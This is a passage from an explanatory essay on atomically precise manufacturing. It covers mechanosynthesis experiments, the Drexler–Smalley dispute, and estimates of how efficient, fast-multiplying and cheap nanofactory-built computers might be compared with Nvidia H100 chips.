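The machinery would then press the tip against the growing part at a chosen spot, where the reactive group forms a new bond. The group is now bonded to both the tip and the part, and one of those bonds breaks when the tip pulls back. If the tip's bond breaks, the group stays on the part, and the tip goes back to pick up another group. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis, because mechanical force and position determine the reaction. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a solution,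 and the chemist picks conditions that make the desired reaction the most likely.

Working this way requires a vacuum, because a stray molecule of water or oxygen would react with an exposed tip. It also requires stiffness, because everything vibrates at room temperature. The typical displacement of a tip from its intended position is

displacement = √(kT / stiffness)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, so that kT is about 4 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A tip held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nm, which is small compared with the 0.15 nm between bonded carbon atoms. At 0.1 newtons per metre it wanders by 0.2 nm and would often strike the wrong atom. For this reason Drexler's designs use diamond and similarly hard solids.

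The small parts would then go to larger machines, which would join them into bigger blocks and pass those on. If each stage joined eight cubes into one cube twice as wide, twenty stages would turn 100 nm blocks into an object about 10 centimetres wide, because 2^20 is about a million. Most of the chemistry would happen at the smallest scale, and the later stages would only have to fit finished surfaces together. Drexler also expects each nanoscale device to handle one kind of input, so a nanofactory would need many specialised devices to be versatile. It could make only what its programming language could specify.

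Chips are harder to build than a block of diamond because they combine conductors, semiconductors and insulators. Intel's processors of 2015 used about a third of all non-radioactive elements. Drexler argues that chipmakers need many of those elements only because of how they make chips today. Some keep neighbouring materials from mixing when the wafer is hot. He thinks that carbon nanotubes or copper for the wires, silicon or diamond for the transistors and a few insulators would be enough. This is chemically plausible, but it addresses only the choice of materials. Nobody has published a complete atomic design for such a working processor along with the steps for making it.

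### Two ways to get there

One route starts from biology. Proteins and DNA fold into exact shapes in water, so a designer who chooses the right sequence gets trillions of identical parts without placing atoms individually. Drexler proposes building a kind of 3D printer from such molecules. Light signals would control its motors, which would move the head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. At each chosen site, the head would remove a protective chemical group, and a building block drifting in the solution would then attach there.

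Drexler accepts that such a printer would be too soft to position small molecules. He suggests using it to build stiffer machines, which would then build even stiffer ones. Each stage would use less liquid, until a dry nanofactory became possible. An intermediate machine might control a molecule's position but rely on random thermal motion to orient it correctly.

The second route starts with scanning probe microscopes. In a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), a sharp metal tip is held less than a nanometre above a surface, and a small electric current flows across the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so the microscope can map single atoms. A stronger pulse or a slight push can move them. In 1990, IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) gives more weight to a 2003 Japanese experiment in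 which a related instrument picked up single silicon atoms and put them back by mechanical contact alone.

Open Philanthropy reports that Drexler and one of his critics, the physicist Richard Jones, both favour the biological route to APM, and that another critic, the physicist Philip Moriarty, was more enthusiastic about probes. Biology makes vast numbers of parts, though in materials that bend, while probes give direct control but work on only one spot at a time.

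### One atom at a time

One gram of carbon, a little less than the weight of the silicon in an H100 processor, contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. A probe that placed one atom every second, which is generous by present standards, would need 1.6 million billion years to place them all, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. The table shows how this time changes with the speed of the probe's tip.

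| Atoms placed per second by each tip | Time for one tip to build a gram | Tips needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 million billion years | 580,000 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1.6 trillion years | 580 trillion |
| 1 million | 1.6 billion years | 580 billion |

The circuits occupy only the top few micrometres of a chip, roughly a hundredth of its thickness. Building only that layer atom by atom would cut every figure by a factor of about 100, but this helps little in the first row. If tips were spaced 10 micrometres apart and each placed one atom per second, the array needed to build a full gram in a day would cover 58 square kilometres, about the area of Manhattan.

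The last row is Drexler's case. If a conveyor moves molecules at 10 centimetres per second, with one every nanometre, 100 million of them pass a given point each second. Drexler divides this by 100 to allow for the machinery's other tasks, which leaves a million operations per second. The assembly arm in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms, according to Rintamaki. If those atoms are mostly carbon, 580 billion such arms would weigh only about 50 micrograms, though the rest of the factory would add a great deal to that.

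The throughput problem rules out building a nanofactory directly with microscopes, but not nanofactories altogether. A probe placing one atom per second would need 46 days to assemble a single 4-million-atom arm, even if it never made a mistake. To get billions of arms, the arms would have to build more arms. Forty doublings would turn one machine into about a trillion. The time each doubling would take is covered with the estimates of computing power.

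Existing tools show a similar trade-off between fineness and speed. Donald Tennant surveyed lithography methods in the 1990s and found that the area a tool could write per second fell with the fifth power of the feature size:

area written per second = k × resolution^5

Tennant published the relationship, now called Tennant's law, in a 1999 book chapter. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law, Part 2* puts k at about 4.3 per cubic nanometre per second in 1995. Lecture slides from Northwestern University, which cite the same book, use ångströms and square micrometres per hour, and their constant converts to the same value. Two of the five powers come from geometry, because halving the pixel's width quadruples the number of pixels in a given area. The other three reflect the finding that a pixel takes longer to write as its volume shrinks.

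The 1995 value of the constant k in Tennant's law implies that one tool would take about seven years to cover a square centimetre at a resolution of 10 nm, and more than 700,000 years at 1 nm. The law describes a trend among instruments and is not a law of physics, so k rises as tools improve. Optical lithography also avoided most of this slowdown for decades by printing a vast number of pixels at once.

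Drexler's claim that smaller machines work faster is compatible with this trend, because the tools in Tennant's survey were large instruments making small marks. A nanoscale arm would have almost no mass to move and only a few nanometres to travel. The law is therefore a much better guide to how slowly today's instruments would build the first nanomachines than to how fast those machines would run.

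### What the laboratories have done

The most developed technique uses a scanning tunneling microscope (STM) to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. A single layer of hydrogen coats the silicon and makes it much less reactive. Electrons from the STM's tip can knock off individual hydrogen atoms, exposing reactive silicon. Zyvex Labs' *Atomically-Precise Nano-Imprint Lithography* describes how the Texas company turns these patterns into templates for nanoimprint, the stamping method used in machines that Canon sells. Titanium oxide grows on the exposed silicon and protects it while a plasma etches the rest.

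Zyvex's pixel is 0.768 nm wide and covers two atoms by two atoms. In September 2024 the company copied a test pattern from ASML's newest EUV machine at 40 per cent of its original size, with lines 7.7 nm apart from centre to centre. Later steps lose some of this precision, so the finished template is very fine but not atomically precise. The company's first etched templates, made about ten years before the 2024 pattern, had features of 8 to 10 nm, and its target is 5 nm.

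Zyvex says its tip can write at 1 to 2 micrometres per second. With lines one pixel wide, that covers 770 to 1,500 square nanometres per second, roughly 1,000 times what Tennant's 1995 constant would give at that resolution. At that rate, one tip would still need 2,000 to 4,000 years to fill a square centimetre. Writing one layer of a chip the size of an H100 in a day would take 6 to 12 million tips. Zyvex proposes large arrays in which each tip writes its own small sector, and it argues that speed would grow in proportion to the number of tips. Electron-beam mask writers do not scale this way because their beams repel one another. Zyvex cites a mask maker's private estimate that a machine with 262,144 beams is only about ten times faster than a single-beam writer. The plan makes sense for templates, since a fab can use each one many times, but Zyvex has not reported an array close to the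 necessary size.

Silicon Quantum Computing, an Australian company, uses hydrogen removal to put single phosphorus atoms inside silicon. The operator clears a patch a few atoms wide and lets in phosphine gas, which sticks only to the bare patch. Gentle heating makes a phosphorus atom replace a silicon atom, and more silicon then grows on top. Michelle Simmons, who founded the company, and her colleagues used the method to make a single-atom transistor in 2012. In 2025 the company reported a processor with 11 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer.

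Robert Wolkow's group at the University of Alberta uses the bare silicon atoms themselves as components. Two side by side can share one extra electron, whose position on the left or right atom represents 0 or 1. Electrons in neighbouring pairs repel each other, so suitably arranged pairs can pass a signal along or combine two signals. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes the resulting wires and logic gates as inherently faster and more energy-efficient than ordinary electronics. The physics gives good reason to hope for such gains in single gates, but the experiments took place a few degrees above absolute zero, and nobody has joined enough gates to make a processor. In both the Australian and the Canadian devices, only one thin layer on or inside an ordinary crystal is atomically precise, and only a few atoms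 in that layer matter.

The experiments closest to Drexler's proposal come from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which is backed by the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, a security printer. Its researchers reverse the microscope's usual arrangement by scattering tall, cage-shaped molecules over a silicon surface and holding a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule stands on three legs and acts as a sharp tip that can image the chip and react with it. The top of the molecule is a pair of carbon atoms covered by a protective iodine atom.

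To place a pair of carbon atoms, the researchers remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to mark the site and use a voltage to strip the iodine from a tool molecule. They line up the site with the molecule, switch off the voltage and bring the chip closer in steps of 0.05 nm, taking an image after each step. Eventually the carbon pair bonds to the silicon. When they pull the chip away, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the pair stays on the chip. Since no current flows at that moment, the motion itself drives the reaction.

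In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed nine carbon pairs (18 atoms) in the shape of an X. They also built two four-atom chains, which took four transfers. The first pair went to the right place in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent), and the second, beside it, in 71 of 73 (97 per cent). Extending the first pair into a chain worked in 45 of 49 attempts (92 per cent), and extending the second worked in 27 of 32 (84 per cent). If the steps are independent, the full eight-atom structure would be built correctly about 70 per cent of the time.

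In the companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tested the same tool on a bare silicon surface, without hydrogen. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Because the outcomes were so uncertain, they could aim for a chosen structure only if it took about five steps or fewer. They then made a second tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium. It removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 63 at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin, though the true failure rate could still be nearly 2 per cent. They used this tool to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten atoms.

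The results are impressive, but they come from a company that hopes to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues declare patents and a commercial interest, and have not made their data public. Both papers are preprints, and no outside laboratory has repeated the work. The structures are tiny and lie close to the surface. Each transfer used up a fresh tool molecule, whereas a nanofactory would have to reload its tools millions of times.

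The biological route has advanced faster, thanks to AI. For decades, designing a protein that folds into a chosen shape was slow and unreliable. Programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and newer ones that generate sequences for a desired shape have made it far easier. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies*, Drexler argues that this removes the main obstacle on the path he proposed in 1981, though he accepts that many developments remain, over several generations of materials and devices. The next step on his path is to use designed proteins as components of a machine that places building blocks on command, which involves motors, control signals and reliable chemistry as well as folding.

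Building with DNA has progressed similarly. In DNA origami, short strands fold a long one into a planned shape, and one small batch can contain around 10^12 copies. According to Shvydun and colleagues, a typical flat piece has about 200 points where a designer can attach other molecules, which puts the points roughly 7 nm apart. That spacing is useful for arranging components but dozens of times coarser than the spacing of atoms.

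### The objections from physics

Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that atom-by-atom assembly would need "magic fingers". His first objection was that the fingers would be too fat. A chemical reaction involves all the atoms around the site, perhaps ten of them, and a machine that held each one would not fit into the space. Drexler answered that the machine has to guide only the reactive group, because the surrounding solid keeps most of the atoms in place. CBN's tool supports Drexler's answer, because its cage and legs stay well behind the carbon pair that reacts.

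Smalley's second objection was that the manipulator's fingers would be sticky, so an atom that bonded to them would not come off. Drexler pointed to experiments in which atoms did come off. The CBN results suggest that both were partly right. On bare silicon, the tool failed to deposit its carbon almost half the time, but on a hydrogen-covered surface with a prepared site, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Stickiness looks like a problem chemists must solve for each combination of tool and surface, and they have solved it for very few.

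*Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced the pair of opposing articles in *Chemical & Engineering News* that ended the exchange in 2003. By then Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, according to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded and which took his side. But Smalley argued that enzymes work in water, and that a machine limited to chemistry in water could never make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler replied that his factories would use neither enzymes nor water. The CBN experiments show that guided reactions can take place in a vacuum, although so far only at very low temperatures.

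Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines*, worries that at the nanoscale thermal motion constantly shakes every part and surfaces stick together. The stiffness calculation above, which *Nanosystems* carries out in much more detail, addresses the thermal motion. It works for hard materials but fails for soft ones, so it doesn't support the early machines on the biological route, which Drexler would make of soft material and run at coarser precision.

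A small structure may also fail to keep the shape its designer chose, because atoms at a surface tend to shift into arrangements with lower energy. When Blue and colleagues removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind moved by themselves and formed a new pair across the gap. A designer can allow for such shifts if simulations predict them. Simulations do this well for small groups of atoms, but a machine with millions of atoms has many more places where an unpredicted shift could occur.

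Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that the method would work only for a limited range of materials. This may not contradict *Nanosystems*, which also deals with a limited range. The limits matter for computing because a process that could build diamond but not wires and switches could not make processors.

### The objections from engineering

A machine that obeys the laws of physics can still be impossible to build in practice. Reliability may be the hardest requirement. Building a 4-million-atom arm would take 2 million transfers, each adding a pair of carbon atoms. An even chance of finishing without a mistake would require a failure rate of about one in 3 million per transfer. The best step in Cowie and colleagues' work failed about once in 36 attempts, so the failure rate would have to drop roughly 80,000-fold.

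Builders could relax this requirement by checking their work and repairing errors. Blue and colleagues did so once, when a stray silicon atom landed on the surface and they removed it with another tool. But each check currently requires a new image, which takes far longer than the placement, and a factory running at a million operations per second could not pause for an image after each one. Its tools would have to work correctly almost every time, or its later stages would have to detect and reject bad parts.

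Jones doubts that soft machines could ever build hard ones. Drexler answers that the change can be gradual, with mechanical transport introduced while the machine is still in solution and the liquid removed later. He has not written extensively about that transition, which leaves a large gap in the plan. Each intermediate machine would have to work well enough to build its successor from a different material, using different chemistry.

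Rintamaki lists five milestones on the probe route: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. He considers the first complete. He says that no mechanosynthesised motor exists and that the proposed assembler arm is not well understood. He is sympathetic to APM and finds that the mathematics of *Nanosystems* works well enough to be interesting, even if the real machines turn out slower or weaker than Drexler suggests. But his chapter-by-chapter review covers only the first five chapters, and not yet those on errors, mechanosynthesis and complete manufacturing systems, where most of the dispute lies.

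The official reviews were brief. Open Philanthropy recounts that a US National Academies committee considered APM in 2006 at Congress's request and gave it four pages. The committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them, because nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates, energy efficiency or range of reactions that such a system would eventually achieve. A Royal Society report was more dismissive and found no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature, but it seems to have been assessing the universal assembler of 1986.

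The lack of a published refutation is weak evidence for APM, though supporters sometimes cite it. Scientists who think the design is hopeless have little to gain from spending a year proving it, and a general proof of impossibility would have to cover machines that nobody has yet designed. The lack of a working machine is also weak evidence against APM, since so few people have tried to make one. Drexler blames slow progress on the lack of agreement about feasibility and method, while Jones attributes it to the difficulty of the science. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years, less than the price of a single EUV machine, would significantly enlarge the field.

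The CBN papers also support the National Academies' caution about calculation. Before the experiments on hydrogen-covered silicon, it was unclear whether the carbon pair would break away from the tool's germanium atom or from the chip's silicon. Cowie and colleagues' model put the germanium bond at 5.20 electronvolts and the silicon bond at 5.14, which slightly favoured breaking the silicon bond. In the experiments, the germanium bond broke nearly every time. The 2006 committee had recommended funding experiments to test the abstract models of APM. Twenty years later, such experiments have tested them at the level of a single reaction.

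## How much computing power, how soon and at what price

No one has built a nanofactory, but Drexler published figures for the computers that one could make, and these can be compared with today's chips. The three quantities that matter are how much computing these computers could do per joule of energy, how much a single device could do, and how quickly and cheaply nanofactories could produce more of them. Each depends on assumptions that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the results are ranges that span several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

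### Operations per joule

At its full 700 watts, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far chips of this kind could improve. (CMOS is the type of circuit in nearly all present processors.) They counted two losses, one from switching transistors and one from charging the wires between them:

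energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule for an ideal chip. It assumes that each operation needs 30 to 3,000 switches, at 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules each, and that each switch charges one short wire. The circuit for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so the paper divides by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16-bit precision. That is 207 times as efficient as the H100, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. The same ceiling applies to rival lithography and small fabs, because they would still make chips of this kind.

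The Landauer limit is a more basic constraint. When a circuit erases a bit, it loses the record of whether the bit was 0 or 1, and the laws of thermodynamics require it to give off some heat in exchange. The minimum is

energy per erased bit = kT × ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature

so one joule pays for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note from the institute Forethought, turned this into a ceiling for AI chips. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so at least eight bits disappear. They rounded this up to ten, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.

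Ordinary circuits would fall well short of that. The smallest 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues could design has about 300 transistors and overwrites many intermediate results. A bit held with only the Landauer energy would also flip at random, so they allow 10 to 100 times more energy for reliability. A chip could reach ten erasures per FLOP only if it erased almost none of its intermediate results.

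The two groups also start from different values for today's chips. Davidson and colleagues use 10^13 FLOP per joule, seven times the H100 figure. Most of the gap probably comes from precision, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits and about 9 × 10^12 at 4 bits, and the 4-bit figure is close to the value Davidson and colleagues use. But their ceiling is for 8-bit operations, and an H100 performs about 2.8 × 10^12 of those per joule. Starting from that H100 figure leaves room for about a ten-million-fold improvement in efficiency, compared with the three-million-fold improvement that their own starting value implies.

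Drexler's *Nanosystems* proposes computers that perform 10^16 instructions per joule, which is between the two ceilings.

| | Operations per joule | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1 |
| Central limit for today's chip technology, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 207 |
| Drexler's computer, in instructions | 10^16 | 7,000 |
| Landauer ceiling, 8-bit | 3 × 10^19 | 10 million (H100 at 8-bit) |

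Drexler's figure is about 3,000 times below the Landauer ceiling, so it breaks no known physical law. But Rintamaki, who found it in the conclusions of the book's chapter on manufacturing systems, could not find the calculation behind it. He rates the figure as plausible but vague.

### Computers with moving parts

Drexler's computer uses "rod logic" instead of transistors. Rods about a nanometre thick slide back and forth in channels, and each rod's position represents 0 or 1. Where two rods cross, a small knob on the first blocks the second from sliding if the first is in one position but not if it is in the other. When the clock pulls on the second rod, whether it moves depends on the first rod's position, much as the current through a transistor depends on its gate. A rod that crosses several others moves only if none of them blocks it, and a designer can build any logical function from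 such crossings.

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler estimates that each rod-logic gate would occupy about 10 cubic nanometres, switch in about 0.1 nanoseconds and dissipate less than 10^-21 joules. Transistors are much faster, switching in picoseconds. Rintamaki writes that later research found more sources of friction than Drexler had counted, and he expects rod logic to compete on compactness more than on speed or power. Drexler chose rods because he could model them with more confidence than nanoscale electronics, which are complicated by quantum effects. He wanted to show that a powerful computer was possible, and a nanofactory might well make a better one out of electronic parts.

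*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler mechanical design, in which computers consist of stiff bars connected by hinges, without any sliding parts. Four bars joined in a parallelogram can lean one way for 0 and another way for 1. A fifth bar connects two such parallelograms to make a "lock", which allows only one of them to move at a time. When one leans, the connecting bar tilts with it, and the other jams because its bars are no longer parallel.

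A "balance" uses this to let the data determine a signal's path. It is a bar with a lock at each end, and the clock pushes it in the middle. The end whose lock has jammed stays still, so the other end moves and passes the signal on. The team showed that locks and balances can form every standard logic gate as well as memory, which is enough to build a general-purpose computer.

No one has made a molecular version, in which the bars would be carbon nanotubes or similar structures and each hinge would turn on a single chemical bond. Merkle, Freitas and colleagues calculate that one hinge would lose about 2.4 × 10^-27 joules per movement at 100 million movements a second. A lock contains several hinges and would lose about ten times as much, which is about 100,000 times less than the Landauer limit for one bit. These values come from simulations. *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in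 Molecular Machines* (2017) describes the method, which infers a joint's drag from how it jitters in a short simulation. Each joint was simulated in isolation, but a real computer would pack many together, and neighbouring joints could add friction. The clock that drives them would also lose energy.

### Computing without erasing

In theory, rod logic and link logic gates can both lose less energy than the Landauer limit, but only if they do not erase information. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and gives out one, so the inputs cannot always be worked out from the output. A Fredkin gate takes in three bits and gives out three. If the first bit is 1, the gate swaps the other two, and otherwise it leaves them alone. Running the same gate again restores the original bits, so no information is erased.

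A reversible computer uses gates of this kind for a whole calculation, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its working memory is blank again. Clearing the memory this way does not have to use energy, whereas erasing it directly would.

The machine must also move slowly. An ordinary chip connects a wire straight to the power supply, which wastes energy as heat, and later dumps the wire's charge to ground. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually and lets the charge flow back to the supply afterwards. The loss per operation is then proportional to speed:

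energy lost ≈ (resistance × capacitance / charging time) × capacitance × voltage²

Doubling the charging time halves the energy lost in each operation. The circuit also needs extra wires, and extra steps to run the calculation backward. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing reversible circuits, explains that a partly reversible design saves little energy because the charge can't return to the supply unless the circuit undoes its calculation. Without that step, erasing a bit dissipates the full switching energy, far more than the Landauer minimum.

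Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British start-up Vaire Computing, described the resulting trade-off to FirstPrinciples. Halving the clock speed cuts a chip's power to a quarter, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast chip on half the power. At today's prices, the electricity saved doesn't justify buying the second chip. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years about $3,000. A buyer who halved the speed would spend another $30,000 on a second chip to save $1,500 on electricity. If chips cost almost nothing to make, the same trade would be worth repeating thousands of times, so cheap manufacturing and reversible computing would strengthen each other.

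*Design of a molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (Merkle, Freitas and Allis, 2025) proposes a transistor made of 7,694 carbon and hydrogen atoms. A thread of diamond-like carbon would carry the current, and a carbon nanotube wrapped around it would turn the current on and off. About six electrons would be enough to switch it. At full speed it would switch ten trillion times a second and lose 10^-18 joules each time. A cubic centimetre could hold 10^18 of these transistors and their wiring, but if they all switched at that speed, the cube would release as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb every six seconds.

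If each switch were a million times slower, it would lose only 10^-24 joules. The cube would then perform 10^25 switches per second on 10 watts, the power of a light bulb. Even if one 16-bit FLOP took 48,000 switches, the high end of the range from Ho and colleagues scaled up from 4 bits, the cube would match 200,000 H100s.

Leakage could prevent this. Ten watts across 10^18 transistors is 10^-17 watts each, and at one volt a leak of about 60 electrons a second would use all of it. The lowest leakage that Ho and colleagues consider for silicon transistors is 5 to 30 times higher. Also, only some parts of the 2025 design were tested with quantum chemistry, and its speed and heat figures come from textbook formulas. Damian Allis, one of its three designers, concedes in a commentary, *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (2025), that chemists are a very long way from making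 such a device.

Existing reversible chips are far more modest. Vaire tested one called Ice River in August 2025. Michael Frank, who works for Vaire and built reversible test circuits at MIT in the 1990s, says it was the first to combine reversible logic with an on-board resonator, the pendulum-like circuit that takes back the charge (Science News, *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*). According to Science News' *Low power, high tech*, the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computations.

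Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adding circuit, which fits the 30 per cent (1 − 1/1.41 = 0.29), and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. But BeBeez reports that Vaire said the result covered only the resonator and left out other significant energy uses, so the chip as a whole may have saved no energy. Earley told eeNews Europe that the chip's logic consisted of unoptimised shift registers and adders, and that the second chip will focus on logic.

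Vaire aims to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times more efficient than a conventional one, according to an interview in eeNews Europe. Ice River is evidence that the principle works in silicon at 500 million cycles a second, but it provides little evidence on whether anyone can achieve the other 99.9 per cent of the improvement. Slowing the clock would achieve the rest, but it would require thousands of times more chips.

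### A million H100s on 100 kilowatts

Drexler's list of capabilities, as Open Philanthropy reproduces it, includes a compact parallel computer of 10^15 MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^21 instructions per second. At 10^16 instructions per joule, it would draw 100 kilowatts, about the output of a family car's engine. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, it would match the computing power of a million H100s, which would draw 700 megawatts.

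That equivalence could be wrong in either direction. A simple processor can need dozens of instructions to multiply two numbers with fractional parts. But Drexler allows 10^-16 joules per instruction, which is enough for 100,000 gate operations, and dedicated arithmetic circuits might need only about 10,000 for a 16-bit FLOP, including those in the control circuits. A machine designed for AI might therefore perform ten FLOP with the energy allowed for one instruction.

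Memory capacity looks manageable. A million H100s hold about 80 million gigabytes of memory, or 6.4 × 10^17 bits. If each bit took up a hundred times the volume of one of Drexler's gates, the whole memory would fit into two-thirds of a cubic centimetre.

Moving the data is harder. A million H100s can read about 2.7 × 10^19 bits per second from their memory. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading a bit currently takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, so matching that rate with conventional memory would take 134 megawatts, over a thousand times this machine's entire power budget. To keep memory traffic to a tenth of the budget, the designer would have to cut the energy per bit by a factor of about 13,000. Shorter distances would help a great deal, since charging a wire takes more energy the longer it is. But most data would have to travel less than a millimetre, and training a large model involves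 combining results from every part of the machine.

Heat limits how compact the machine can be. Drexler claims that a cubic centimetre could shed 100 kilowatts if cooled by a slurry of ice particles in pentane, a light liquid hydrocarbon. Rintamaki finds the calculation sound, although it assumes a temperature of 0°C, not the 27°C in Drexler's summary. The slurry absorbs 1.2 × 10^8 joules per cubic metre, so about 0.8 litres would have to pass through that cubic centimetre every second, and a refrigerator outside would have to refreeze the particles. Spreading the machine's parts through a cabinet would make such intense cooling unnecessary, with little drawback except the extra space. A single rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips already gives off about 120 kilowatts and uses ordinary liquid cooling.

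Errors may be the most demanding test. A machine performing 10^21 instructions per second, with 100,000 gate operations in each, performs 10^26 gate operations per second. Heat occasionally knocks a part into the wrong position, with a probability of roughly

error probability ≈ e^(−barrier energy / kT)

To hold errors to about one per second, the barrier between 0 and 1 must be about 60 kT, or 2.5 × 10^-19 joules. If the machine has to put that much energy into a gate and can lose only 10^-21 joules, it must recover at least 99.6 per cent of that energy each time. AI training can tolerate some wrong digits, so the barrier could be lower, but not by much, because errors also affect the control circuits. Parts can also break permanently, and Rintamaki criticises Drexler for assuming that they fail quickly and obviously, when slow, hidden faults could corrupt results for a long time. Spare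 parts and constant checking would use up some of the computing capacity.

Taken together, these doubts justify a wide range.

| Assumption about a 100-kilowatt machine | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Ten FLOP for the energy of one instruction | 10 million |
| Drexler's figure, one instruction as one FLOP | 1 million |
| Central limit for today's chip technology | 30,000 |
| Drexler's figure with a thousandfold shortfall | 1,000 |

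The third row is a useful reference point because it does not depend on *Nanosystems*. If nanofactories could make nothing better than ideal versions of present-day chips, 100 kilowatts would still run about 30,000 H100-equivalents, or between 6,000 and 150,000 given the uncertainty of that limit. The last row assumes that friction, data movement and error correction each reduce efficiency by about a factor of ten. Such a machine would be only seven times as efficient as an H100, and buyers would then prefer good silicon chips. A careful planner should probably plan for 10,000 to a million H100-equivalents, and treat the higher figures as possible only if reversible logic works nearly as well in practice as in theory.

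### How quickly the machines could multiply

The number of these machines that could be built depends on their doubling time, which is how long a stock of them takes to build an equal number of new ones. Twenty doublings multiply a stock about a millionfold, and forty about a trillionfold.

| Source of the doubling time | One doubling | Twenty doublings | Forty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's nanofactories | 10,000 seconds | 2.3 days | 4.6 days |
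| Slowest "consequential" APM | 3 days | 60 days | 120 days |
| World stock of AI chips, recent growth | 7 months | 12 years | 23 years |
| Automated robot factories without APM | 1 year | 20 years | 40 years |

Drexler's figure of 10,000 seconds is a little under three hours. Rintamaki traces it to a calculation in which a one-kilogram system builds a one-kilogram product in about an hour and gives off 1.1 kilowatts of heat. He remains sceptical because the result depends on every motor, gearbox and sensor working nearly as efficiently as Drexler assumes. The three-day figure comes from Ben Snodin, who defined the three grades of APM. He uses it as a threshold for calling APM consequential, not as a prediction of what a real nanofactory would achieve.

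The estimate for robot factories assumes today's physical technology, with AI systems doing all the planning and control. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. At that rate, factories could reproduce their own value in about two years, and running them day and night under better management might cut this to one. A second estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the robots would also have to build new factories instead of renting space in old ones, which raises the estimate to about a year.

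The stock of AI chips has been growing faster than that, but chips do not reproduce themselves. The stock grows because the rest of the economy supplies the money, machines and power, and because each generation of chips is better than the last. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a new fab still takes years to build and that bringing new technology into an existing one takes many months.

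Robot factories would also improve with practice. If every three doublings halved the time the next ones took, a rate of learning roughly in line with the economy as a whole, twenty doublings would take about six years instead of twenty. Smaller machines might double faster. Some bacteria double in less than an hour, fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so nothing known about complex machines that build themselves from raw materials rules out doubling times of days. But flies and bacteria cannot make computer chips, and a system that has to make all its own parts and a varied range of products would probably be slower.

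The 2.3-day estimate also leaves out what is needed before and during the doublings. The first kilogram of nanofactory must already exist, and a million kilograms of nanofactories need power and a steady supply of pure feedstock. At 1.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the final doubling, from half a million machines to a million, would draw about 200 megawatts for three hours. At three days per doubling, it would draw about 8 megawatts, which is much easier to supply. A design fault discovered halfway through would force the operators to start again from an earlier stage. Months are therefore a more believable estimate than days, even for a nanofactory that works well, and the first few models would probably take longer.

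### What one machine would cost

At Snodin's maximum of $1,000 per kilogram, a cubic centimetre of diamond, which weighs 3.5 grams, would cost $3.50. If the whole computer, with its internal channels and connectors, weighed a kilogram, it would cost $1,000. A million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion.

That comparison leaves out most of what the owner would have to pay for.

| Item | Cost | Assumption |
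|---|---|---|
| Computer | $1,000 | 1 kilogram |
| Power supply and cooling | $100,000 to $1 million | ordinary equipment for 100 kilowatts |
| Electricity for five years | $440,000 | 10 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Share of design costs | $50,000 | $500 million over 10,000 machines |
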